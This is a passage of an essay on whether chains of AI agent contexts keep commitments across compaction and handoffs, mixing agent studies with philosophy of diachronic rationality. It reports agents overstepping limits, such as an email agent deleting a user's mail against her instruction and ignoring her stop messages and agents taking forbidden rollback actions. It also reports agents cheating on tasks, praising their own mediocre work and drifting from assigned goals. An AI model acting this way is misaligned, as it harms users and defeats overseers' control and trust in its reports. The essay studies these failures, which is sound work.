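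The chain could avoid the problem by summarising its full history again whenever it received new information, but this is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13, and that writing the summary would take about 26 minutes. Most agents in use therefore build each new summary on the previous one, even though they keep the full history in storage.

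Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this gradual rewriting can do damage even when no facts change. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes and had the model write lessons for itself from the correct solutions. When it drew its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of rewriting. When it rewrote them after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% by the tenth round. The experiment shows that the same material can produce very different notes depending on when the model summarises it, though it didn't test revision after news.

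### Recording reasons and using them

Current systems aren't always instructed to record reasons when they compact a context. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction instruction used by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The instruction lists "key decisions made", constraints, user preferences and next steps, but doesn't explicitly include the reasons for the decisions. Such a summary might include M's licence as a constraint, but could easily omit the finding that M was otherwise better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that compaction can keep a decision but obscure the observations that supported it.

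*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that recorded reasons help. In its simulated chats, an assistant should publish software only if it passes verification. A library might pass because a component passed, and the component might pass because the key that signed it was valid. Many sessions later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key, but doesn't name anything that depended on it. An assistant that remembered the verdicts as separate facts still published 62% of the items that failed because of something they depended on.

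The researchers then had the assistant's memory record what each verdict depended on. An ordinary program checked these links and withdrew every verdict that had lost its support. The assistant now published only 0.3% of such items, and it ran 37% fewer checks than an assistant that verified everything.

This worked because the memory recorded the links at the same time as the verdicts. The assistant published 9.4% of the failing items when the user described a dependency in an earlier session than the verdict, and 22.1% when the description came later. It published 1 of 370 failing items when all the links were in place, compared with 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A chain should therefore record its reasons at the same time as its decisions.

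The idea dates from the 1970s, when programs called truth maintenance systems recorded the justification for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion if the justification failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this to notes in ordinary language. If an agent has planned a trip around a hotel and then learns that the hotel is full, their system marks the old information about the hotel as superseded and the claim that depended on it as needing verification. It keeps the decision to book only as history. An unrelated note about a similar hotel remains current.

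Their results are weaker evidence. Following the links reduced wrong answers from 11 to 3 in 300 questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also supplied the links, whereas the contexts in a chain would have to write their own. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the source, version and reason behind each claim, along with any checks that earlier revisions left unfinished. Context 19 could then record that it had chosen M but had not yet tested it on accented names.

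Links tell a context which decisions to reconsider, but the context still has to reach the right new decision. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measured the two abilities separately. Their test assistants store facts that they have worked out from someone's records, such as a list of important contacts, defined as people with whom the user has had a certain number of recent meetings. Then the user changes the definition. If m is the share of affected facts that the assistant fails to flag, r is the share of flagged facts that it works out correctly again, and a is the share of unflagged ones that are right anyway, then

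> share correct after the change = (1 − m)r + ma

An assistant that flags everything has m = 0, so its score is r. With a small open model, an assistant that never noticed the new definition got 7.5% of the affected facts right, and one that noticed nearly every change got 6.7% right. Noticing the change didn't help because the model was bad at counting meetings across many records. When an exact program did the counting, at least 91% of the answers were right. Programs that the models wrote themselves raised accuracy most of the way to that level, and a stronger Claude model came close to the exact program's accuracy when it could see all the relevant records.

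Choosing between L and M after the licence changes is much easier, and a good note should be enough for it. The clinic's estimate of how many hours of doctors' time it needs is more like the list of contacts. The record should include the formula and figures behind the estimate, so that a program can repeat the calculation when one of them changes.

Recording every reason would fill the notes with material that no later context needs. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) found that people and AI systems under-recorded the reasoning behind their work in all three cases it studied, and recommends keeping the reasoning that someone would later need to assess a decision. For the choice of library, that reasoning is the licence and M's advantages. The note can replace the speed measurements with the number of the log event that contains them. A context with unexpected news about either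 library can then look up the original comparison without summarising the whole history again.

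## Do working AI agents keep their commitments across contexts?

The clinic's chain was invented to illustrate the argument, so it isn't evidence of how real agents behave. Researchers have run real agents through long tasks and counted how often they abandon an instruction or a goal. When an agent does this, the fault can lie with the record, the model or the procedure. The record fails if the commitment never reaches the context that needs it. The model fails if it has the commitment in its context and acts against it. The procedure fails if the harness allows a forbidden action that a simple check would have stopped. One accident can involve all three failures, and the best-known case probably did.

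### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which Yue says caused the agent to lose her instruction. It started deleting emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down there.

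All the accounts rely on Yue's own posts, but they differ on the damage. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt to delete them.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the instruction was easy to lose because Yue had given it in the chat, which compaction shortens, and it wasn't in the memory file, which compaction leaves alone. This was a failure of the record, and also of procedure, because nothing in the software required her approval before a deletion.

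But a lost instruction can't be the whole explanation. Screenshots quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* show that Yue told the agent several times to stop while it was working, and it carried on. Those messages were new, so the earlier compaction had not removed them. The model may have received them and not acted on them, or the harness may not have passed them on in time. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but her messages were longer than that. Yue wasn't sure of the cause. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

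Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote in its memory file, as a hard rule, that it must get approval. The rule mattered more than the apology because later contexts would read the file.

Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford has called for audits that trace such a failure from end to end. An audit of a case like Yue's would need the exact text in the model's context at each deletion, because a list of deleted emails alone wouldn't show whether the model had forgotten an instruction or ignored it.

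### Repeating the accident a hundred times

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the accident. They gave an agent access to a mailbox and asked it to suggest deletions, but not to delete anything until told to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When its context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions. The researchers ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds and five wordings of that message.

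In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

The researchers then repeated the test with the same summaries and mailboxes, but restated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so restoring a lost commitment was not enough to ensure that the agent acted on it. One mitigating factor is that the summary could be misleading as well as incomplete. In one published example, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that found such a conflict between its summary and its latest instruction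 should have asked the user which was right.

The experiment bears mainly on List and Pettit's attitude-to-action standard. If the harness had simply blocked deletions until the user approved them, it would have prevented all 30 failures in the first set and all 13 in the second.

### What summaries leave out

Compaction also loses instructions that aren't about emails. Wang and colleagues planted 15 different instructions in long histories of chats, tool use and online research, then had various programs compact the histories. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. Old instructions may have looked irrelevant because most of the histories were stitched together from separate conversations. But the programs did little better with 126 instructions that were already present in real coding tasks, where the best program kept 28.6%.

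Instructions were much more likely to survive in shorter histories. In tool-use histories of only 10,000 tokens, about 90% survived. Instructions near the end of a history usually did better than those at the start, and repeating an instruction helped up to a point. The clinic's manager made her request only once, in context 3, which is close to the worst case.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on tasks that take hours. In one type of task, the agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The first message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original program. After each compaction, the agent has only the summary to remind it of these rules. An AI judge counted how many were missing:

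| Summary | Average number of rules missing (out of 3) |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

Because each summary builds on the last, a rule left out of one is rarely restored later. Rules dropped out even though the harness explicitly prompted for constraints that should persist. The results also varied widely by model, which the overall averages don't show. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. A bad summary can therefore result from the model that wrote it, even when the model that reads it makes no mistakes.

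Yet Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about equally well whether the harness compacted their contexts at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Only GPT-5.3-Codex clearly did worse with more frequent compaction, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on reproducing published machine-learning research. With two runs for each task and setting, the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is kept. An agent that forgets what it has built can look at its files, but a rule about how to build it may exist only in the conversation. They found the same pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users, who gave 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The promise to the clinic's manager is vulnerable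 in the same way, because nothing in the export code records that she needs a week's notice.

High scores on long tasks are therefore weak evidence that a chain keeps its commitments. But a rule's absence from a summary doesn't always explain why an agent breaks it. Some agents in the rebuilding task began cheating before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in view. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may even lead an agent to omit it from a summary, since the agent has little reason to repeat a rule it is already breaking.

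Keeping a complete copy of the history does not clearly solve the problem. In one version of the experiment, the harness saved the whole history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model's score rose by more than the margin of error, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores don't show whether the agents ever reread the rules in the file.

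A more promising remedy is to store instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any lasting instruction onto a list, which the harness added to the compacted text. The list included 90% to 95% of the planted instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

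*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) proposes a similar division of the whole record. A harness would have to keep every constraint intact, but could merge or summarise preferences and discard past events freely. This is right for promises but too loose for past events. Context 25 could correct the chain's mistake only because the record showed that context 23 had used Wednesday's traffic to test the hosting company.

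### Taking the rule away on purpose

When an agent loses an instruction in a real session, many other things change at the same time. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed only the instruction. They had five models work in simulated offices on tasks such as fixing a faulty service. In that task, the agent could prepare to restore an earlier version of the software but needed the release owner's approval to restore it. Partway through the task, the forbidden action became available. The agent could always finish without it, for example by reporting that it was blocked or asking for help.

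In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether the agent had the rules and whether the software would carry out the forbidden action:

| Rules in view? | Forbidden action possible? | Runs | Runs in which the agent took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 300 | 9.3% |
| no | yes | 300 | 55% |
| yes | no | 300 | 0% |
| no | no | 300 | 0% |

These figures clearly separate the three kinds of failure. The 9.3% is the model's failure, because those agents had the rules and broke them. The rise to 55% when the rules were missing is a failure of the record. The zeros in the last two rows show that a procedure can prevent violations by making the action impossible, though they also follow from the design, since the software blocked the action. Telling the agents that the work was urgent had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and the action was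 possible.

In ten new tasks, the agents took the forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs without the rules and in none of 250 runs with them. In four of these tasks, compaction led to the forbidden action only when the summary left out the rules. The agents took it in 87% of 100 runs with that summary, in none of 100 runs with a summary that kept the rules, and in none of 100 runs with the full history.

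This is strong evidence that a line in the record can govern what an agent does. The researchers left the rules out deliberately, so it doesn't show how often working agents lose such lines. The experiments on real summaries are better evidence of that.

### Taking over from an agent that went astray

Even a complete record can pass on bad habits. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested, and linked it to the agents' growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the context filled up.

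*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated investment fund whose only goal was profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to care about the environment instead. Over 30 steps and ten runs, the newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly. The researchers then gave them the history of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted from the goal, and had them run the fund for ten more steps.

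Several of the models that had been steady on their own now drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The correct goal was in the instructions throughout, so these were failures of the models.

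In another version, the fund was supposed to reduce emissions at first and then switch to profit. After taking over, several models put new money into profitable companies but didn't sell the environmental shares their predecessor had bought. They applied the profit goal only to new decisions. Similarly, context 18 in a chain might store a second clinic's appointments in universal time, as the rule requires, but not correct a batch that an earlier context had wrongly stored in local time.

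A model's past behavior could also keep it from adopting a new goal. The researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions so that the goal was to reduce emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit. Their behavior was steady, but a group agent also needs a way to revise its goals.

The successors received the full history rather than a handoff note, so the results don't transfer directly to a context reset. A short note might protect a chain by leaving out dozens of bad examples. All the successors in the main test inherited the same history. When Menon and colleagues moved the experiment to a hospital emergency room, with five runs for each model, most of the models recovered well. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at noticing that a predecessor went wrong.

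### Agents that praise their own work

A chain should also respond to evidence, including evidence that its own work is poor. Anthropic found that when its agents were asked to judge their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. So if the context that built the exports writes "exports work", that is weak evidence for the chain.

The engineer who studied the problem had a separate agent, the evaluator, judge the finished application by clicking through it as a user would. At first, the evaluator was also too lenient. It found real faults, convinced itself that they didn't matter, and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs and rewrote its instructions until its judgments were reasonable. Separating the jobs helped because making a separate judge sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of itself.

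The two agents also agreed in writing, before each stage, on what would count as finished. For one stage of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 tests. This is a small working example of one run making a commitment and another run holding it to that commitment.

To test the full harness, the engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same one-sentence request for a game maker twice, once without the harness and once with it. The program Claude built without the harness looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The program it built with the harness had some odd physics and a wall that the engineer couldn't get past, but its games were playable.

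This is a single demonstration, and the engineer judged the results. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the solo run. It had a planner that expanded the request into 16 features, so the improvement can't be credited to the evaluator alone. The harness used compaction without context resets, so the comparison doesn't test handoff notes. The demonstration supports the narrower claim that a procedure for checking work can catch faults that the builder leaves in.

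How much procedure an agent needs depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because it finished early, failing to act on a plan that was still in its context. Opus 4.5 didn't need resets for this. With the later Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages and found that the evaluator was unnecessary for work the model could already do reliably. On a harder job, a music program, the evaluator still found that the record button didn't record. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs behind these comparisons, so they are best read as an engineer's experience.

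### Measuring whether an agent stays the same

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, tried to measure an agent's stability directly, with five scores:

| Score | What it measures | Bearing on a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Whether repeated starts from one prompt give the same name and role | Little, since a chain can keep its promises under any name |
| Continuity | Whether the agent can recall earlier information within a session | Whether the record reaches the model |
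| Consistency | Whether it answers reworded versions of a question in the same way | Part of consistency, but not whether different judgments fit together |
| Persistence | Whether it describes itself and its goals in the same way in later sessions | Whether goals carry over |
| Recovery | Whether it returns to its original state after being misled and corrected | Response to correction |

The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so its results are mostly of historical interest. It scored zero for identifiability in every experiment, and its other scores varied by test. It failed the consistency test when the researchers reworded factual questions, whether or not they asked it to reason step by step.

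One experiment comes close to a context reset. The agent learned something in one session, such as a company's plan to expand into a new region, and then started a second session with or without access to a memory of the first. It got a perfect persistence score in both cases, and it made better plans without the memory.

The perfect scores are hard to trust. An agent with no access to the first session shouldn't be able to repeat a goal that it learned only there. It probably scored well because both sessions began with the same description of the agent. The formula also barely distinguishes small differences from large ones when there are only two sessions. It divides the difference between successive descriptions by the largest difference observed (plus a tiny constant) and subtracts the result from 1. With only two descriptions, those two differences are equal, so the score is 1 if the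 descriptions match exactly and close to 0 for almost any mismatch.

Even a better score of this kind would measure only what an agent says about itself. Plans were worse in the session with memory, which suggests that retrieving information and using it well are separate abilities, and a chain needs both.

### Is it the chain or only the current context?

Even if a chain does everything right, a sceptic can say that its latest context is just capable and cautious, and would have behaved well without any commitments from the past. Some evidence supports this. In the ten new tasks that Ying and colleagues used, hy4-preview avoided the forbidden action in 70% of runs without the rules, while MiniMax-M2.7 avoided it in only 8%. With the rules, both models avoided it every time, so the rules accounted for 30 percentage points of hy4-preview's result and 92 of MiniMax-M2.7's.

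The inbox experiment shows that an agent can behave well without keeping a commitment. After compaction, 70 of the 100 sessions ended without a deletion, but the instruction had survived in only 23 of them. In the other 47, the agent had lost the instruction and happened not to break it.

An engineer could tell the two apart by rerunning context 20, which handles the request for faster exports, many times with each of four notes, using the same model throughout. A notice period of eleven days is useful because no model would choose it by chance.

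| Note given to context 20 | What it does if the record guides it | What it does if it relies on its own good sense |
|---|---|---|
| Intact: the manager gets a week's notice | Warns her and waits a week | Perhaps warns her, with no fixed wait |
| Promise removed | Often renames the columns at once | The same as before |
| Promise altered: eleven days' notice | Warns her and waits eleven days | The same as before |
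| False report added: the faster method keeps the column names | Tests the method, finds the error and corrects the note | Tests the method, but may leave the note as it is |

The false report tests for blind obedience to the notes. A context that obeyed every line would pass the first three tests, but a rational chain should treat a promise as settled and a report as open to checking. If context 20 trusted the false report and renamed the columns, the chain would be following its record into an error that a simple test could have caught.

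Ying and colleagues have in effect compared intact and missing rules, but they wrote the summaries themselves, whereas a chain has to write its own. A fuller test would start with the manager's request at context 3 and let the contexts write every note up to context 20. The engineer would then count how often the promise was in view when context 20 changed the export code, and how often the context kept the promise in those cases. If the promise was usually missing, the record would need improving. If it was usually in view but the context broke it anyway, a better model or a block in the harness would help more.

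Even if the chain passed, the sceptic could say that context 20 had read a note and followed it. That would explain the one decision, but not how the right note came to be there. To test that, the engineer could have the manager change the notice period in context 10 and cancel the promise in context 25, with a switch to a different model in context 15. A chain that kept the new period under both models, and dropped the promise once the manager cancelled it, would be following a commitment that no single context or model had carried from start to finish. The engineer would have to leave the notes alone throughout, because otherwise the chain might be relying on the engineer's memory instead of its own.

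## Does rationality require anything of a chain across time?

Rerunning a chain can show whether it keeps its commitments, but not whether it ought to. Suppose one context decides how to build the clinic's reminders, the next chooses a different design, and the third goes back to the first design, though nobody has learned anything new. Each decision might be sensible on its own. Some philosophers think something has still gone wrong, because rationality includes *diachronic norms*, requirements on how your attitudes at one time relate to your attitudes at another. Others think rationality only constrains how your attitudes fit together at a single time.

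### Judging each context by itself

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that rationality doesn't require you to agree with your past self any more than with other people. He compares Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics during a single day without any new evidence, with a conference where different physicists hold the same range of views at once. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists may have different evidence, while Frank's stays the same all day. If the physicists all had the same evidence, they would, in his view, have to agree too.

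His view combines two claims. The first, *Synchronicity*, is that what you ought to think now doesn't depend directly on what you thought at other times. Your past matters only through its effects on your present state of mind, such as your memories. The second, *Impartiality*, is that your beliefs about your own past or future opinions should count in the same way as your beliefs about anyone else's.

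One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that destroys a woman in New York and creates an exact copy of her in each of two other cities. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of the copies, as both or as neither. But whichever view is right, each copy should follow the evidence she has. Hedden infers that the norms of rationality shouldn't mention personal identity. Chains can branch in this way, because an engineer can start two contexts from one handoff note. Both contexts should check the failing test, whichever of them is the "real" successor.

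On this view, a handoff note is testimony. Hedden thinks you should adopt the opinion of anyone you regard as an expert, meaning someone who has more evidence than you and assesses it rationally. Your past self can be an expert on things you have since forgotten, such as what you ate for breakfast ten years ago. Context 3 is nearly an expert on its conversation with the clinic's manager, but not on the export code, which later contexts have changed.

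Testimony can also be worthless even when it is true. In an example Hedden takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, a coin toss decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains as you arrive. If you go by the mountains, you can be certain of your route on the way, but once you arrive you should give it only a 50% chance, since you would have the same memory either way. *Conditionalization*, the standard rule for updating probabilities, instead requires you to remain certain, because it lets you change your opinion only when you learn something, and you have learned nothing new about your route.

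A chain could easily lose the evidence that justified an earlier belief. Suppose half the clinic's backups fail, and a faulty harness writes "backup succeeded" after every attempt. A context that watched a backup succeed can be sure that it did. If the next context knows about the fault and has only the note, it should give that backup a 50% chance of having succeeded. A rule that required the chain to stay certain would be a bad one.

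### A loss that is no context's fault

The best-known argument for Conditionalization is that anyone who breaks it will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Hedden's figures can be applied to two contexts in the clinic's chain. Context 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that the hosting company will raise its price and, if it does, a 75% chance that the clinic will leave. Context 2 learns that the price has risen, but puts the chance of leaving at only 65%. A bookmaker offers each context bets that the context considers exactly fair, adding a cent to make each one attractive.

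| | Price rises, clinic leaves | Price rises, clinic stays | Price doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, first bet | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Context 1, second bet | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Context 2, one bet | −$35 | +$65 | no offer |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The chain loses five dollars whatever happens, and gets back a cent or two.

Hedden compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what they judge best and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He says that neither prisoner is irrational, and that the pair isn't either. Anyone who insists that two stages of one person must do better is assuming the diachronic norm that the argument was supposed to prove.

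That defends the two contexts well, but it is a weaker defence of the chain. A group agent is supposed to have a procedure for forming common judgments. The prisoners have none, and nobody takes them for a single agent. If the chain bets on the clinic's behalf, the clinic can reasonably complain about the five dollars even if it can't blame either context.

Hedden would expect ideally rational contexts to avoid such losses, because he accepts *Uniqueness*, the claim that a body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs. On this view, Frank's fault is that most of his opinions don't fit his evidence, and people who always follow their evidence will have fairly stable beliefs as a by-product. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) doubts this explanation. If your evidence includes what you believe, then wild changes in your beliefs also change your evidence. If it includes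 only your present experiences, it is too limited to support much. This problem is less serious for a chain than for a person, because the entries in a chain's record stay the same when a context changes its mind.

But Hedden himself finds Uniqueness less plausible for preferences than for beliefs. Rationality doesn't require you to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. When a chain has to choose between two equally good options, the evidence alone won't ensure that its contexts choose the same one.

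### Two designs and a coin

Suppose the clinic's reminders could use either of two designs, A and B, which would be equally good once finished. Each takes three consecutive contexts to build, and switching throws away the work. A chain that sticks with one design needs three contexts. If every context instead chooses by tossing a fair coin, the chain needs seven on average.

Let x be the average number of further contexts needed when one third of a design is done, and y the number when two thirds are done. With one third done, the next context either adds another third or starts the other design, which leaves one third of that one done. With two thirds done, it either finishes or starts the other design. So

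> x = 1 + ½y + ½x
>
> y = 1 + ½x

These equations give x = 6 and y = 4. Adding the first context to x gives an average of seven contexts, more than twice as many as a chain that keeps its plan needs. Only a quarter of coin-tossing chains finish in three contexts, and about 17% are still unfinished after ten. Yet each context can defend its coin toss by pointing out that the two designs are equally good.

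### Why planners keep their plans

Michael Bratman has long argued that planning agents have a reason to be steady over time. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) describes how plans settle questions, raise new ones about how to carry them out, and rule out options that don't fit. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, where neither value outweighs the other. If the young man decides to stay and then changes his mind, he governs himself at each moment, because each choice expresses something he cares about. But by *shuffling* between the two, he governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his decision.

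Bratman doesn't want plans to be rigid. A law student who has conclusive reason to move from criminal law to tort law would be stubborn not to. Plans have levels, and the student still plans to earn a law degree after the change. The coin-tossing chain likewise never gives up its plan to build reminders. Bratman would still fault the chain for shuffling, because it could have kept the lower-level plan too.

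To explain why this steadiness matters, Bratman compares one person's activity over time with several people acting together. The philosopher Carol Rovane has also explored this parallel. When I plan today to do something tomorrow, I intend to do it by way of the intention I will have then, and tomorrow I intend to follow through on today's plan. The details I fill in later have to fit those I have already settled. In this sense I act "together" with myself. The comparison is only partial, because people who act together influence each other, while my later self can't affect my earlier one. The two also can't strike a bargain, because the earlier self won't be there to see whether the later one keeps it. Bratman notes that building a cathedral over several generations has the same one-way structure. This is also the best human model for a chain, where context 1 builds a third of design A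 for later contexts to complete.

However, Bratman is describing one person, and he says that "together" is a metaphor. It is in dispute whether a chain is one agent, so we can't criticise it for governing itself badly as if we already knew it had a self to govern. His account also relies on the agent having self-governance over time as one of its ends. A context might care about finishing the reminders without caring whether the chain governs itself, unless its training or instructions gave it that concern.

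Planning is also generally useful, but Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, argues that this doesn't fully explain why you should keep to a plan in a particular case, so he appeals to self-governance. *On self-governance over time* (2021) accepts that self-governance can support norms that apply at a single time, but doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can support norms in the same way. If those doubts are right, usefulness may be the only reason for a chain to keep its plans.

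### A reason to continue today

Hedden's side has a simple answer to the case of the two designs. If context 2 knows that a third of A is done, it should continue with A, because A needs two more contexts and B needs three. This isn't the sunk cost fallacy, because the reason to continue depends on how much work remains, not on how much the chain has already done. Context 3 has an even stronger reason to continue, and the chain finishes in three contexts without any norm about the past.

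Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, extends this sort of answer to plans that nobody has started to carry out. Replying to earlier work by Bratman, he points out that deliberation takes agents like us time and effort, so we store our conclusions as intentions and rely on them later without reconsidering the reasons. It is irrational to drop such an intention if you believe that you remember it correctly and that it is still warranted. You can judge whether it is warranted without deliberating again, by asking whether you are better placed to decide now than you were then.

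This is a sensible rule for contexts. Context 2 should reopen the choice of design if it has learned something relevant or can examine the options more thoroughly, and otherwise keep the design. Ferrero notes that the rule applies only to an intention you still have. Although the intention comes from the past, the conflict is between attitudes you hold at the same time. If you have forgotten the intention, the rule doesn't tell you to adopt it again.

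### When the note leaves out the progress

Suppose the handoff note records neither the chosen design nor the progress made, and the contexts don't look at the code before choosing. They might pick a design by coin toss and take seven contexts on average to finish. This pattern would violate a diachronic norm, but context 2 couldn't obey the norm, since it doesn't know which plan to keep. The useful criticism is of context 1, which had every reason to write down what it had built, or of the harness, which didn't prompt it to.

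Even with such a poor note, the contexts needn't do as badly as the coin.

| How each context chooses | Average number of contexts |
|---|---|
| Keeps the recorded plan | 3 |
| Knows the progress and takes the shorter route | 3 |
| Knows nothing and tosses a fair coin | 7 |
| Knows nothing, but has a 90% chance of choosing A | 3.7 |
| Knows nothing, but always takes the design listed first | 3 |

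The fourth row might describe contexts that have the same weights and therefore the same taste in designs. The case in the last row doesn't require memory either, because a context that expects its successors to face the same choice has a reason now to choose in a way they are likely to repeat.

This steadiness is only habit, though, as it was in the chain that had lost its rule about universal time. If the note left out a request for B, the habit would not preserve the request.

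### When contexts want different things

Good notes don't help if the contexts disagree about which outcome is better. Suppose two models take turns, one preferring A and the other B, and each would accept an extra day's work to get its favourite. Context 1 starts A. Context 2 could leave A to be finished on day three, but it starts B instead, and context 3 then drops B and starts A again. If this goes on, the clinic never gets its reminders.

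Each context can foresee this, and would rather finish the wrong design than none. But context 2 would do better still if it switched and context 3 yielded, and context 3 can hope for the same from context 4. Foresight doesn't settle which of them should yield. A norm of keeping to the plan would settle it, and the clinic would have design A on the third day.

A defender of Hedden could reply that these contexts are supposed to work for the clinic. If the record shows that the clinic values speed over ease of repair, both models should choose by that ranking today, whatever they would prefer themselves. This is a good reply, since a group agent needs common goals anyway. But no recorded ranking covers everything, so the harness also needs a default rule, such as keeping a design until somebody records new evidence against it. This rule resembles the "modest plan conservatism" that Bratman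 defends. Hedden need not object to it, because it gives each context an instruction in the present.

Sometimes the disagreement is only temporary. In one of Bratman's cases, you resolve in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party that evening. You know that at the party you will think it better to drink more, and that you would regret doing so the next day. Bratman argues that if you care enough about governing yourself over time, you can keep the resolution without acting against your own standpoint. He contrasts this with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which someone rewards you for deciding to drink a disgusting toxin later. By the time you are due to drink it, you already have the reward and would regret doing so, so self-governance doesn't require you to drink.

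A context could use this test of later regret. Suppose context 2 spends all day on the worst fault in design A and comes to favour B. Before switching, it could ask whether a context at the end of the job, knowing the same facts, would be glad of the change. The test is harder to apply to a chain than to a person, because the last context may run on a model with different preferences.

### Judging the whole run

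So far, the case against diachronic norms has been about one context at a time. Podgorski thinks this repeats a mistake in Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that an arrow never moves because it occupies a single place at any instant, but motion happens over an interval. Similarly, if a policeman shouts "Don't move!", you can disobey him over a second or two, but not at any single instant. Podgorski grants that your present state of mind may settle what you ought to believe now, but he argues that there are also norms for processes that take time, such as reasoning.

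His best example compares two worlds. In the first, a woman gains some evidence and reasons her way to a new belief. In the second, lightning strikes a woman halfway through the same reasoning, and she forgets the evidence and stops. Elsewhere in that world, lightning happens to put a stranger's brain into the same halfway state, and the stranger goes on to form the belief. The struck woman's mental states before the lightning, followed by the stranger's after it, match the series in the first world. But nobody in the second world has formed a belief in response to evidence.

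A context reset stops one run halfway and starts another, but context 13 starts where it does because of what context 12 found and wrote down. If norms govern causal processes, we can judge reasoning that crosses a reset as a whole, without deciding whether the two contexts are the same agent. We could also criticise a chain for taking seven days to do a three-day job, even if every context had an excuse. Dietrich and List's dynamic rationality likewise applies to a whole process of revision.

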